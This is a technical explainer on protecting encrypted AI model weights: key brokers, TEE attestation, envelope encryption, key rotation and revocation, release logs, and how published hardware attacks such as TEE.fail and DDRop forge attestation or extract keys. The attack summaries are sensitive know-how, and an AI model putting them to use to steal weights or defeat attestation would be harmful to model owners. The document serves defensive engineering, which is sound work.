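# Rotating and revoking the encryption keys of AI model weights after a hardware platform is compromised

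## How encrypted weights and their keys reach a server

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers therefore encrypt the weights before storing or sending them. To answer a user's question, though, a server calculates with the actual values of the weights, so it must hold them in decrypted form. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic judged these not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models need.

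The server often belongs to someone other than the model's developer. The developer may rent it from a cloud provider, or a customer may want the model on its own machines so that its data never leaves them. The developer can ship the weights encrypted and withhold the key. A service called a key broker then releases the key only to a server whose hardware produces a signed report showing that the server runs approved software in a protected environment. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture of this kind for companies that want to place proprietary models in their customers' data centres.

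All of this depends on hardware that researchers keep finding ways to break. After each break, the owner of the weights has to decide whether to keep releasing keys, which machines to exclude, which keys to replace and whether to re-encrypt the weights. Engineers loosely call any of these measures "rotating" or "revoking" keys. Each measure's effect depends on where the keys and weights are at the time, which is easiest to follow in a normal model load.

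### Protected environments and their reports

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area or virtual machine whose memory the server's operator should be unable to read or change. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read everything inside them. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

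An attestation is a signed report that identifies the software loaded into a TEE. As the TEE starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of that software, called a measurement. It signs a report containing the measurement with an attestation key, a secret key that is either stored in the processor or certified by the processor's own key. A remote party checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads to the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

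The main platforms differ in how much they protect and measure. Intel SGX protects an enclave, which is a portion of a single program, and its report identifies the code in that enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits existing cloud software better, according to *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025). A TDX report, or "quote", covers the machine's boot chain: the firmware, the kernel and the small file system from which the kernel starts. On AMD chips, a separate small processor on the same die generates the encryption key for each virtual machine, measures the machine's initial image, and signs the report with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

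Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to extend to them. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. Each chip carries a private signing key fused into it at manufacture, and a verifier compares the GPU's report with a manifest of known-good measurements. According to the documentation for Intel's attestation service, a GPU's protected environment relies on the CPU's protected environment to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that passes between them. A broker that guards model weights therefore needs evidence from both. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe software that places the GPU report in a free field of the TDX quote, so that the CPU's signature covers both.

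The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the TEE to protect anything. For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues count AMD's silicon, firmware and handling of root keys, along with the customer's own code. They also include the party that houses the machine, which must not physically attack the running chip. In a cloud, that party usually also runs the hypervisor, so the design trusts it not to attack the chip physically but treats it as an adversary in its role as hypervisor operator.

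A security version number is a counter that the vendor raises when a firmware component receives a security fix. The attestation evidence includes these numbers, so a broker can refuse to release keys to any machine whose firmware falls below a chosen minimum.

Even a report that passes every check has two limits. First, a measurement identifies software but doesn't establish that it is safe, so a virtual machine with a backdoor in its image will still produce an accurate report. Second, and more important here, the report may be forged. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that a signature by a genuine attestation key looks the same whether it was made by the processor or by an attacker who has extracted the key. Researchers have extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which made forged reports possible.

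### Data keys and master keys

Owners of weights commonly use envelope encryption, which has two layers of keys. A symmetric data key, which both encrypts and decrypts, encrypts the weight file. A master key encrypts the data key and stays inside a key management service or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. The encrypted, or "wrapped", data key is tiny and can sit beside the file in ordinary storage. NVIDIA's NVCF platform protects service credentials the same way, using a single master key to wrap the keys that encrypt customers' secrets.

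A good key management service never hands out the master key. It offers a few operations, such as "decrypt", to callers that its policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that reading the weights then depends on having permission rather than knowing a key. Permission is much easier to withdraw than knowledge, which helps with revocation, but it also makes the policy worth attacking. In their example, an intruder takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and edits the key policy to allow himself to decrypt them, all without having to interact with a TEE.

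The owner can avoid that by running a key service on its own machine. It then has to build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering task. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this for models that need protection from state-sponsored attackers. But an attacker who breaks the TEE then gets the master key along with everything else.

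Each processor can instead derive its own storage key from a secret fixed in the chip, as SGX can, without a separate service. Zhou and colleagues object that the secret cannot be updated, so a chip that has leaked it stays vulnerable after the flaw is fixed, and that no other machine can read what the chip encrypted. Their system therefore moves the keys to an independent service.

### One model load from start to finish

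NVIDIA's architecture for self-hosted virtual machines, last updated in June 2026, is a realistic example of this sequence. The validated set-up in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* consists of Dell servers with AMD SEV-SNP and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. One service from the security company Fortanix runs the attestation workflow, and another releases the model key.

The model provider builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the model, writes the policy for releasing keys, and loads the keys and policy into the key management service. The image contains the inference server and what that server needs to start and to attest, and has remote login disabled. The platform operator, who may be the customer, then configures the firmware and GPUs and launches the virtual machine.

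According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on attached storage, or downloaded from a file server after boot. The host handles only ciphertext in all three cases, so where the weights are stored matters little for secrecy.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of these steps. The verifier, the component that checks evidence, sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. A program inside the machine collects the CPU's report, the GPU's report and the measurements of the guest software, all bound to that nonce so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier compares this evidence with its reference values and consults the verification collateral, meaning the vendor-signed certificates, revocation lists and version tables that apply to the report. Stale evidence, unexpected firmware,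 an unknown measurement, a disabled security feature, revoked collateral or a GPU in the wrong mode leads to a refusal.

A change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server alters the measurement, and the provider has to approve the new value before the server can receive production keys again. This makes routine updates laborious, but it also lets the provider exclude a specific software version later.

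If the evidence passes, the key broker confirms who is making the request and releases the key over a secure channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the cryptography of such a release in their own reference design:

1. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and places the public half in its attestation report, so that the hardware's signature covers it.
2. The TEE sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key management service.
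3. The service verifies the report and unwraps the data key with the master key.
4. The service encrypts the data key to the temporary public key and returns it. Only the TEE that holds the private half can open it.

The first step ties the key to one machine. Without it, an attacker could forward a valid report from somebody else's server and receive a readable key. Fortanix uses a variant in which the TEE's certificate request includes the attestation evidence. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, binds the temporary key to the report in a similar way. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because, as Pogorelec found, it runs in one ordinary Python process, uses synthetic reports, and skips the cryptographic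 check of the GPU.

Once the virtual machine has the data key, it decrypts the weights in protected CPU memory and encrypts them again to send to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on machines with several GPUs, the links between GPUs are encrypted too. The inference server then starts accepting requests.

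Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, a log entry records the machine's identity, the image version, the measurement, the policy version, the decision and the time, but not the keys themselves. Operators will mostly read these entries to find out why a server did not start. After the hardware is compromised, the owner uses them as the release log, a record of which key went to which machine and on what evidence.

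### Four operations under two names

People use "rotation" and "revocation" for at least four different operations:

- Creating a new master key version gives the key management service a new key for wrapping data keys from then on, while data keys wrapped earlier still depend on the old version.
- Rewrapping decrypts a data key and encrypts it again under a new master key, which changes the small wrapped key and leaves both the data key and the weight file as they were.
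- Re-encryption decrypts the weight file and encrypts it again under a new data key, so the old data key cannot open the new file, though it still opens every surviving copy of the old one.
- Refusing future releases changes the broker's policy or disables a key, so that some or all machines can no longer obtain the data key, and it alters no key and no file.

Vendors' documents do not always distinguish between creating a new master key version, rewrapping a data key and re-encrypting the file. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* has a single entry for rotating a model artifact or a model key, and gives the expected effect as a change in the file's digest, the key's identifier or the release policy. The difference matters to an owner who fears that someone has stolen a data key. Neither a new master key version nor rewrapping helps, because the stolen key still decrypts the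 file. Re-encrypting the file with a new data key helps only if the thief has not yet obtained a copy of the old file.

### After the key is released

Once the broker has released a data key, that key and the plaintext weights are in the server's memory, and the broker cannot take them back. Common serving software keeps the weights in GPU memory permanently for speed, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting that memory.

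A key broker's refusal to release a key takes effect the next time a server requests it. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, disabling a model key should make decryption fail when the machine boots or the service starts. This doesn't affect a server that has already loaded the model. The server's operator can remove the plaintext weights by shutting down the virtual machine, but the broker can't do this. Shutting it down also doesn't affect any copy that has left the machine.

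Some designs limit how long a server can keep working without fresh approval. Patidar and colleagues describe a network of hardware contributed by anonymous owners, in which each virtual machine attests again roughly every 72 minutes. A machine that fails attestation goes offline and receives no further work, even though it obtained its disk key at boot.

The Weight Custody Manifest also requires its software to renew its authorisation on a schedule, and to stop serving and wipe the key if the authorisation lapses. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE cautions in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the memory has been cleared. Even a reliable wipe depends on approved software running in an intact TEE, and it cannot erase a copy of the key that an attacker has already taken.

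## Designing the keys so that they can be replaced

A model's owner cannot recall a data key that has left a compromised machine, but it can decide in advance how much each key can decrypt and keep a record of where each key goes. Both are easy to set up when the owner first encrypts the model, but hard to change once other companies' data centres hold copies of the encrypted file.

### How much one data key should open

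The owner of a 2 TB model might split it into 32 files, or shards, of 62.5 GB each and deliver the model to ten sites with 20 servers each. The owner could use one data key for the whole model, one per shard, one per site, or a new one for every copy it releases to a server.

| One data key per | Keys | Different encrypted versions | What one leaked key opens | Servers that need a new key after a leak |
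|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 (2 TB) | The whole model, from any copy | 200 |
| Shard | 32 | 1 (2 TB) | 1/32 of the model, from any copy | 200 |
| Site | 10 | 10 (20 TB) | The whole model, from that site's version only | 20 |
| Released copy | 200 | 200 (400 TB) | The whole model, from that server's version only | 1 |

Using many keys rarely causes a problem, because wrapped keys take up little space. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts every tensor, meaning every weight matrix, under its own random data key. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors, and the wrapped keys and other metadata added 178 KB to the file.

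The cost comes from the different encrypted versions. With a single model key, the owner encrypts once and every site can mirror the same file. If each released copy has its own key, the 20 servers at a site can no longer load from one shared file, and the owner has to encrypt another 2 TB for each server it adds.

Shard keys seem to limit the damage most, but only if the owner spreads the model over several servers and the broker gives each server only the keys for its own part. A server that runs the whole model needs all 32 keys, so whoever breaks into it gets them all. In CryptoTensors, once the policy check passes, the broker sends the master key to the program that loads the model, and the master key unwraps every tensor's data key. Against an attacker who can read that program's memory, 707 keys therefore protect the model no better than one would. Zhu and colleagues designed the format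 to protect against someone who has the file but no keys, so this attack is outside its scope. A broker that kept the master key and unwrapped only the data keys a server needed would close the gap.

Site keys and copy keys have a different limit because every version contains the same weights. A thief who holds one site's key and that site's file has the whole model, so re-encrypting the files at the other nine sites does not help. These keys help when the thief has the key but not yet the file. The owner then has one site's file to guard and replace, while 180 servers elsewhere carry on as before. If a stolen key turns up, the owner can also tell which site it came from.

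### Encrypting a terabyte file in segments

AES-GCM is the usual encryption algorithm, whatever a data key covers. It takes a key, a plaintext and a nonce, and returns a ciphertext of the same length with an authentication tag, normally 16 bytes, that lets the recipient detect any change. It numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter, encrypts each counter value, and combines the result with the block. Because the counter can run out, NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the US standard for this algorithm, limits one message to 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB). A 2 TB file therefore needs at least 30 messages.

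Much smaller pieces are more practical because the recipient must not use any of a message's plaintext before checking the tag, which covers the whole message. With messages of maximum size, a server would have to hold 64 GiB of unchecked data before it could use the first byte. If the pieces are small, the server can check one, pass it to the GPU and start on the next, or process many in parallel.

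Suppose the owner chooses segments of 64 MiB, or 67,108,864 bytes:

- 2 × 10¹² ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 29,802.3, so the file has 29,803 segments.
- The tags add 29,803 × 16 bytes, or about 477 KB.

Each segment needs its own nonce. If two segments encrypted under one key share a nonce, the same values mask both, so an attacker who sees the two ciphertexts can learn how their contents differ. According to NIST, the attacker can probably also forge tags from then on. NIST requires the probability of any repetition to be at most 2⁻³².

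With random 96-bit nonces, the chance that at least two of *n* nonces coincide is roughly *n*² ÷ 2⁹⁷. For *n* = 2³² (about 4.3 billion), this gives 2⁻³³, which is just inside the requirement, and the standard limits each key to 2³² encryptions. The example file takes 29,803 encryptions, so one key could encrypt about 144,000 such files before reaching the limit. In practice, the owner is therefore constrained by message length rather than the number of nonces.

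Encrypting weights in small segments can exceed NIST's limit of 2³² encryptions per key with random nonces. The encryption library that AWS offers its customers splits data into 4 KB frames by default, so a 2 TB file becomes 488 million frames. With random nonces and a single key, the ninth file of that size would exceed the limit, and a team that saves checkpoints every few hours could get there within days. The library avoids the problem by deriving a new key for each file and numbering the frames instead of drawing random nonces. NIST's limit does not apply to 96-bit nonces built from a fixed part and a counter. Counters are also preferable because random nonces leave the algorithm with less than 128 bits of security, as Preuß Mattsson calculates in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*.

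NIST is also planning a wider variant of the algorithm that would allow 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) included no draft text. For now, owners who encrypt weights have to work within the existing limits.

### Binding each segment to its place

Separate tags allow a new attack in which somebody who controls the storage swaps two segments, drops the last thousand, or inserts one from an older release. Every tag would still be valid because each segment is verified on its own.

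*Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption* (Fábrega, Len and colleagues) describes STREAM, the standard way to detect that segments of an encrypted file have been moved or cut off. STREAM builds each segment's nonce from (*N*, *i*, *b*), where *N* is the same for the whole file, *i* is the segment's number, and *b* is 1 for the last segment and 0 for all others. The recipient works out the nonce from the segment's position. If an attacker moves segment 7 to position 9, the recipient uses the nonce for position 9 and the authentication tag doesn't verify. If the attacker cuts off the end of the file, the new last segment was encrypted with *b* = 0, so it fails when the recipient checks it with *b* = 1.

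Tink, Google's open-source cryptography library, uses a close relative of this scheme. According to Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)*, nobody can remove a segment, reorder the segments or move one into another file without detection. For every file, Tink draws a random salt and a random 7-byte prefix, and then computes:

- file key = HKDF(key, salt, associated data)
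- nonce of segment *i* = prefix (7 bytes), then *i* (4 bytes), then *b* (1 byte)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. The associated data is any text that both sides must supply identically. An owner can include the model's name, release number and shard number in this text, so that a file from an earlier release fails to decrypt under the current release's label even if the original key has not changed.

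The check for a missing end has a weakness, because the recipient reaches the last segment only after processing all the others. Google warns that an attacker can still truncate files if a program confuses "end of file" with "decryption failed". *SEAL Cipher Suites and Instantiations* (Sullivan, 2026), a draft internet standard, includes an optional value, computed over all the segments and the segment count, that a reader can use to check that the set is complete. CryptoTensors instead lists the nonce, tag and position of every tensor in a signed file header. The wrapped data keys are in the same header, so an owner who rewraps them in an emergency must also sign the header again and needs the signing key at hand.

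Nonces that depend on position also restrict how the owner can change a file. Tink's users must re-encrypt the whole file to change one segment, because new content at an old position would repeat a nonce. In Sullivan's variant for write-once files, a writer who is interrupted must likewise start over with a fresh salt. Interruptions are likely enough with 2 TB files that the encryption software should handle them correctly from the start.

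Some owners will also have to consider certification. Fábrega and colleagues report that the nonces of STREAM and Tink do not comply with FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The data company Snowflake rejected both for its large files and helped develop a compliant alternative. An owner who expects government customers should settle the format before encrypting anything, because changing it later means encrypting every file again.

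When file keys are derived from a parent key, as in Tink and AWS, a leaked file key opens only one file, and nobody can calculate the parent key from it. A leaked parent key opens every file whose key was derived from it. If the server in the TEE receives the parent key and derives the file key itself, as an application using Tink normally would, a broken TEE exposes the parent key. It is safer for the broker to derive the file key and release only that key.

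### A master key for each type of platform

Published attacks usually break one processor family at a time, so an owner can prepare by giving each type of platform its own master key. HashiCorp's *Data encryption and key rotation* describes the same pattern, used for a different purpose, in the company's access-management product, Boundary, where each organisation or project has a separate key that encrypts only its own data keys.

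For model weights, the owner would create one master key for AMD SEV-SNP machines and another for Intel TDX machines, and configure the key service to use each key only for requests with the matching type of attestation report. If SEV-SNP is broken, the owner disables its master key. The key service can then no longer unwrap data keys for requests with SEV-SNP reports, whether real or forged, and the TDX machines are unaffected.

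Separate master keys for SEV-SNP and TDX are not enough if both wrap the same data key. An attacker who took that data key from an SEV-SNP machine could use it to decrypt the file stored at a TDX site. To prevent this, each hardware family needs its own data key and its own encrypted copy of the weights, which in the example increases storage from 2 TB to 4 TB. Even then, the separation protects only the TDX copy. An attacker who also has the SEV-SNP copy can decrypt it with the stolen key and obtain the same weights.

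GPUs complicate the grouping because a server's protection depends on both its CPU and its GPU. An owner with two CPU families and two GPU families has four combinations, and a break of any one family affects two of them. Chip generations can matter too. The extraction of attestation secrets described earlier affected first-generation SEV-SNP chips. An owner with one group for all SEV-SNP machines would have to stop the newer ones too, at least until it had separated them from the older ones.

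The layer above the master keys needs the same attention. In Boundary, a single external root key encrypts the top key of every organisation and project, so a leak of the root key undoes the separation between them. Likewise, if the key service runs in a TEE, a break of that processor family can expose the master keys for all the others.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the keys in their system, dstack, portable, so that an application can move from a vulnerable machine to one from another vendor and still read its data. The application can move quickly after a platform is compromised because nothing has to be re-encrypted first. The drawback is that the data on every platform depends on one root key.

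### Rotating the root: dstack and Oasis

dstack derives each application's keys from the root key and an identifier calculated from the application's code and configuration. In the simpler of its two versions, every node of the key service holds a full copy of the root key, so one broken node gives it away. The other version divides the root key into shares with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. A chosen number of shares, *t*, is enough to reconstruct the key, while *t* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

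The system supports two kinds of rotation, which offer different protection after a leak. In the first, the nodes replace their shares but keep the same root key. An attacker who has collected *t* − 1 old shares must then start again, which helps against someone who breaks into nodes one after another. However, all derived keys also stay the same, so a leaked root key or application key still opens everything it did before.

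Root key rotation creates a new root. Both roots are valid for a handover period while applications re-encrypt their data under keys from the new one, and the service then destroys the old root. As with any re-encryption, a leaked old key still decrypts any old files that somebody kept. Until the handover ends, it also decrypts data that applications have not yet re-encrypted. Zhou and colleagues present rotation as a way to limit exposure when a TEE fails, which is fair for root rotation provided that the attacker cannot reach the old ciphertext.

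Oasis is a blockchain network that runs confidential programs in Intel SGX enclaves. *ADR 0022* (2023), an Oasis design proposal, has the network's key-manager enclaves create a new random master secret in each rotation period and number it as a new generation. One enclave generates the secret and encrypts it for the others, and the network adopts it once a majority has stored it. Each secret has a checksum computed from that secret and the previous checksum, so an enclave can verify any secret it receives.

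Each generation is random and independent of the last, so somebody who breaks an enclave cannot calculate future secrets. Oasis states that a compromised enclave cannot reveal master secrets generated after its upgrade or obsolescence. But a broken enclave that is still a member receives each new generation, and the attacker reads it too, so the protection starts only when the network removes or upgrades the enclave.

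Older secrets get no such protection, since every enclave that joins copies all previous generations. An attacker who breaks a single enclave therefore obtains all of them. Oasis calls its secrets "forward-secret", a term cryptographers more often use for the reverse guarantee, that a break today does not expose past keys. In Oasis's own test, copying took 45 seconds for ten secrets and more than 21 minutes for 10,000.

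If an owner encrypts a weight file under generation 3 and never re-encrypts it, every enclave at generation 50 still holds the secret that decrypts it. The proposal lets programs re-encrypt their data under the latest generation, and the file benefits from newer generations only if this is done. An owner who uses this design for weights should change it so that a server receives only the secret for the generation its file needs, and should delete old secrets once no file depends on them.

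The general case for scheduled rotation is also weaker for weights than for most data. HashiCorp recommends regular rotation partly because it reduces the number of messages that one stolen key exposes. This works for a database that keeps adding records, each encrypted under the current key. A model is one large message, so every key in the rotation decrypts all of it, and it stays valuable for as long as people want to run it.

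### What the release log has to record

After a break, the owner has to find out which data keys ever reached an affected machine. To answer that question, each entry in the release log should contain at least:

- the identifier and version of the data key, along with the encrypted file it opens (the version of the master key is not enough, because a data key survives rewrapping unchanged);
- the chip identifiers of the CPU and of each GPU, since a machine can change its name or its owner and keep its chips;
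- the security version numbers in the report, one for each component;
- the firmware versions and the measurement of the software;
- the time of the release;
- a hash of the complete attestation report, with the report itself in separate storage.

The last item matters because nobody knows in advance which detail the next attack will depend on. If the attack depends on a setting the log doesn't record, the owner can look it up in the stored reports and use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered the reports.

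A report may also contain values that can be interpreted only with other records. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the owner of a small add-on to a model releases the add-on's key to a TDX machine. The report's free field holds a hash of seven items, including the owner's random challenge, the key of the encrypted connection, the session number and the workload's identifier. The owner needs all seven to prove later that a report belonged to a particular release, so it should store them with the report. Before releasing the key, the owner also signs the hash together with the purpose of the release, and this signed statement would make a good log entry.

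dstack records approvals of new code and the start of each key rotation on a blockchain, where no single party can quietly edit them. A record of approvals shows which software was allowed to obtain keys. It does not replace an entry for each release to each chip.

Suppose that an owner uses two platforms, X and Y, and has this log, shortened to the columns that matter here:

| Date | Data key | Platform | Chip | Security version |
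|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | K1 | X | A17 | 22 |
| 9 March | K2 | Y | T04 | 7 |
| 2 April | K1 | X | A31 | 24 |
| 15 April | K3 | X | A17 | 24 |
| 6 May | K4 | X | A52 | 22 |

In late May, the vendor of platform X announces a flaw that it had fixed in security version 24. A filter for releases to platform X below version 24 finds K1 and K4 but misses K3. To find all three keys, the owner should first list the chips that ever reported a version below 24, which are A17 and A52, and then list every key that went to those chips on any date.

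K3 reached chip A17 after the update, but it is still at risk if an attacker could have taken a lasting secret from the chip while the chip ran version 22. The owner has to judge that from the details of the attack. The security versions also come only from the machines' own reports, and a forged report can contain any version number.

The log also shows which other chips use the suspect keys. Chip A31 never ran the vulnerable firmware, but it uses K1, so it also needs the replacement key. K2 and the machines on platform Y can stay as they are. If the owner had used a single data key for the whole model, that key would appear in all five rows, and every server would need a new one.

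## Working out what a published break exposes

A release log shows which keys reached the machines of platform X. Which of those keys an attacker could have taken depends on the attack. Some attacks expose only the keys that a server already holds, while others let an attacker ask the broker for keys that no affected server ever received. To find out which case applies, the owner has to read the researchers' paper and the vendor's bulletin with four questions in mind:

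1. Does the attack read a TEE's memory, let a false TEE pass attestation, or extract the attestation key?
2. Does the attacker need only control of the host's software, or physical access to the machine too?
3. Which processors does it affect?
4. Does a fix exist, and does an attestation report show which machines have it?

### What the attacker can take

In the example log, K1, K3 and K4 went to platform X and K2 went to platform Y. Suppose the owner has also prepared K5 for a new model, and the broker's policy allows releasing K5 to platform X, but no server has requested it yet.

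If the attack reads a TEE's memory, the attacker can take K1, K3 and K4, but only from machines whose host the attacker controls. K5 is safe until the broker releases it to such a machine. Even a small leak can expose the full 2 TB weight file, because an AES-256 data key is only 32 bytes long and the host usually already stores the encrypted file. An attacker who recovers the key can then decrypt the file on another computer.

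If the attack lets a false TEE pass attestation, K5 is also at risk. The attacker starts a virtual machine that copies out whatever it receives, while the processor reports the measurement of the approved image. The report passes every check, so the broker releases any key that its policy allows for platform X. The attacker still needs a vulnerable machine of that platform. In the published experiments of this kind, the processor itself signed the report and the researchers replaced only the measurement, so the firmware versions and the chip's identity were probably still correct. A broker can therefore use those values to exclude vulnerable machines.

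An attacker with an extracted attestation key can write a report with any measurement and sign it on an ordinary computer. The keys at risk are again K1, K3, K4 and K5, but the requests no longer have to come from a vulnerable machine. One chip's key is enough, even if none of the owner's customers ever used that chip. Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help if the chip was fully up to date when its key was extracted, so somebody has to stop trusting the chip's certificate.

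In all three cases K2 stays safe, provided that the broker releases it only to platform Y.

Two attacks on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential programs in Intel SGX, show the difference. All of its nodes share one master key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers behind the WireTap attack used a forged attestation to join the network's test version and receive its secret seed. In a later attack, described in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) read one node's private key out of its enclave and used it to obtain the master key without forging a report. Better attestation would have stopped the first attack but not the second.

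### Access, affected processors and fixes

Control of the host's software usually means control of the hypervisor and, in some attacks, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). The server's operator controls both. An intruder can take over a hypervisor through the network, but replacing the BIOS is often harder. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) points out that some motherboards start only with firmware signed by their manufacturer. Cloud providers often use their own motherboards, in which case this restriction doesn't stop them.

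If an attack requires physical access, the protection this gives depends on where the server is. In a large cloud, it limits the possible attackers to people who can reach the rack, rather than anyone who can break into the host's software. If the developer ships a model to a customer's own data centre, the customer already has both physical and software access, so the requirement gives very little protection.

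Researchers typically test an attack on one or two processors, and the vendor later lists the processor models it considers affected. An untested processor may still be vulnerable. Fabricked left out AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations for lack of a compatible motherboard that would accept modified firmware. Until the vendor rules a generation out, the owner should treat it as affected if it shares the design that the attack exploits.

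A fix helps a key broker only if the attestation report shows it. If the vendor repairs a component without raising its security version number, repaired and vulnerable machines produce the same evidence. The owner therefore needs to learn from the bulletin which component contains the fix and which version number first includes it.

The table applies the questions to attacks from September 2025 to November 2026. All the attacks require control of the host's hypervisor or operating system, so the second column lists only what else the attacker needs. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

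| Attack | Further access | Result | Processors | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical | Attestation key | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 | No fix, out of scope |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Physical | Memory contents, which can include the SGX attestation key | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | No fix, out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical | Attestation key on Intel, secrets from memory on AMD | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | No fix, out of scope |
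| Fabricked (2026) | BIOS | Memory contents, false TEE | AMD Zen 5, others untested | Firmware fix |
| BreakFAST (2026) | None | Memory contents, false TEE | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Flaw acknowledged |
| Staleus (2026) | None | Memory contents, altered attestation data | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Flaw acknowledged, advisory |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Physical, BIOS | Memory contents and false TEE on Intel TDX | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Of the physical type that both vendors exclude |
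| Mior (November 2026) | BIOS, a plug-in device such as a graphics card | Memory contents, false TEE | AMD Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware dated 12 August, delivery to server makers planned for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | None | Register contents, some memory | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated 12 August, delivery to server makers planned for November |

### Attacks on the memory bus

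A server's memory modules sit outside the processor, so any data a TEE stores there crosses the motherboard encrypted. WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker fits between the processor and a memory module.

They succeed because memory encryption on servers lacks two protections. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise values that recur. It also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot detect whether a memory cell holds the latest value or an old one. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker encryption to a need for capacity, since SGX on client computers encrypted up to 512 MB and Intel wanted the server version to cover 1 TB.

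WireTap only reads traffic on the bus. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. They then forged attestation reports that passed verification by Intel's own library. The team advised the affected networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes and to require some further permission, so a valid report would no longer be enough for admission by itself.

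Battering RAM interferes with the bus, redirecting protected addresses so that the attacker can read and change their contents. The hardware costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. On AMD servers, the attack can compromise the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. Intel (2025) acknowledges that WireTap and Battering RAM can reach SGX attestation keys. It recommends an optional integrity mode that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but only 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have it. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw, so machines already in service can't be repaired.

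For a few weeks, an owner could have answered the third question with "older machines that use DDR4", until TEE.fail showed that the memory bus could be watched on DDR5 machines too. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for watching a memory bus at about $170,000.

Researchers extracted the key that a 5th-generation Xeon uses to certify its attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service gave it the best available status, "UpToDate". With that key, the researchers could certify attestation keys of their own and sign SGX or TDX reports on any hardware. This combines the worst answers to the first and fourth questions, since no version number distinguishes the machines that leak from those that don't.

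The result on AMD was milder because the team did not extract AMD's attestation key. They did recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, in a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. Ciphertext hiding was turned on, but this feature only stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory and does not stop someone monitoring the bus. An owner should therefore classify an attack separately for each platform, treating TEE.fail as key extraction on Intel and as a memory read on AMD.

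A passive interposer gives an attacker only the secrets whose use leaves recognisable patterns in memory, as private keys do in some common calculations, not a full copy of memory. The weights are still at risk because, in the key release described earlier, the server decrypts the data key with a temporary private key. An attacker who recovers that private key and has recorded the broker's response can also decrypt the data key.

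DDRop, which became public in September 2026, is the first interposer that actively interferes with DDR5. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data that still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten. The attacker needs one short visit to install the board and can do everything else from software. DDRop is compact and runs at normal speed, which makes it harder to notice than TEE.fail's bulky equipment, which slowed the memory bus.

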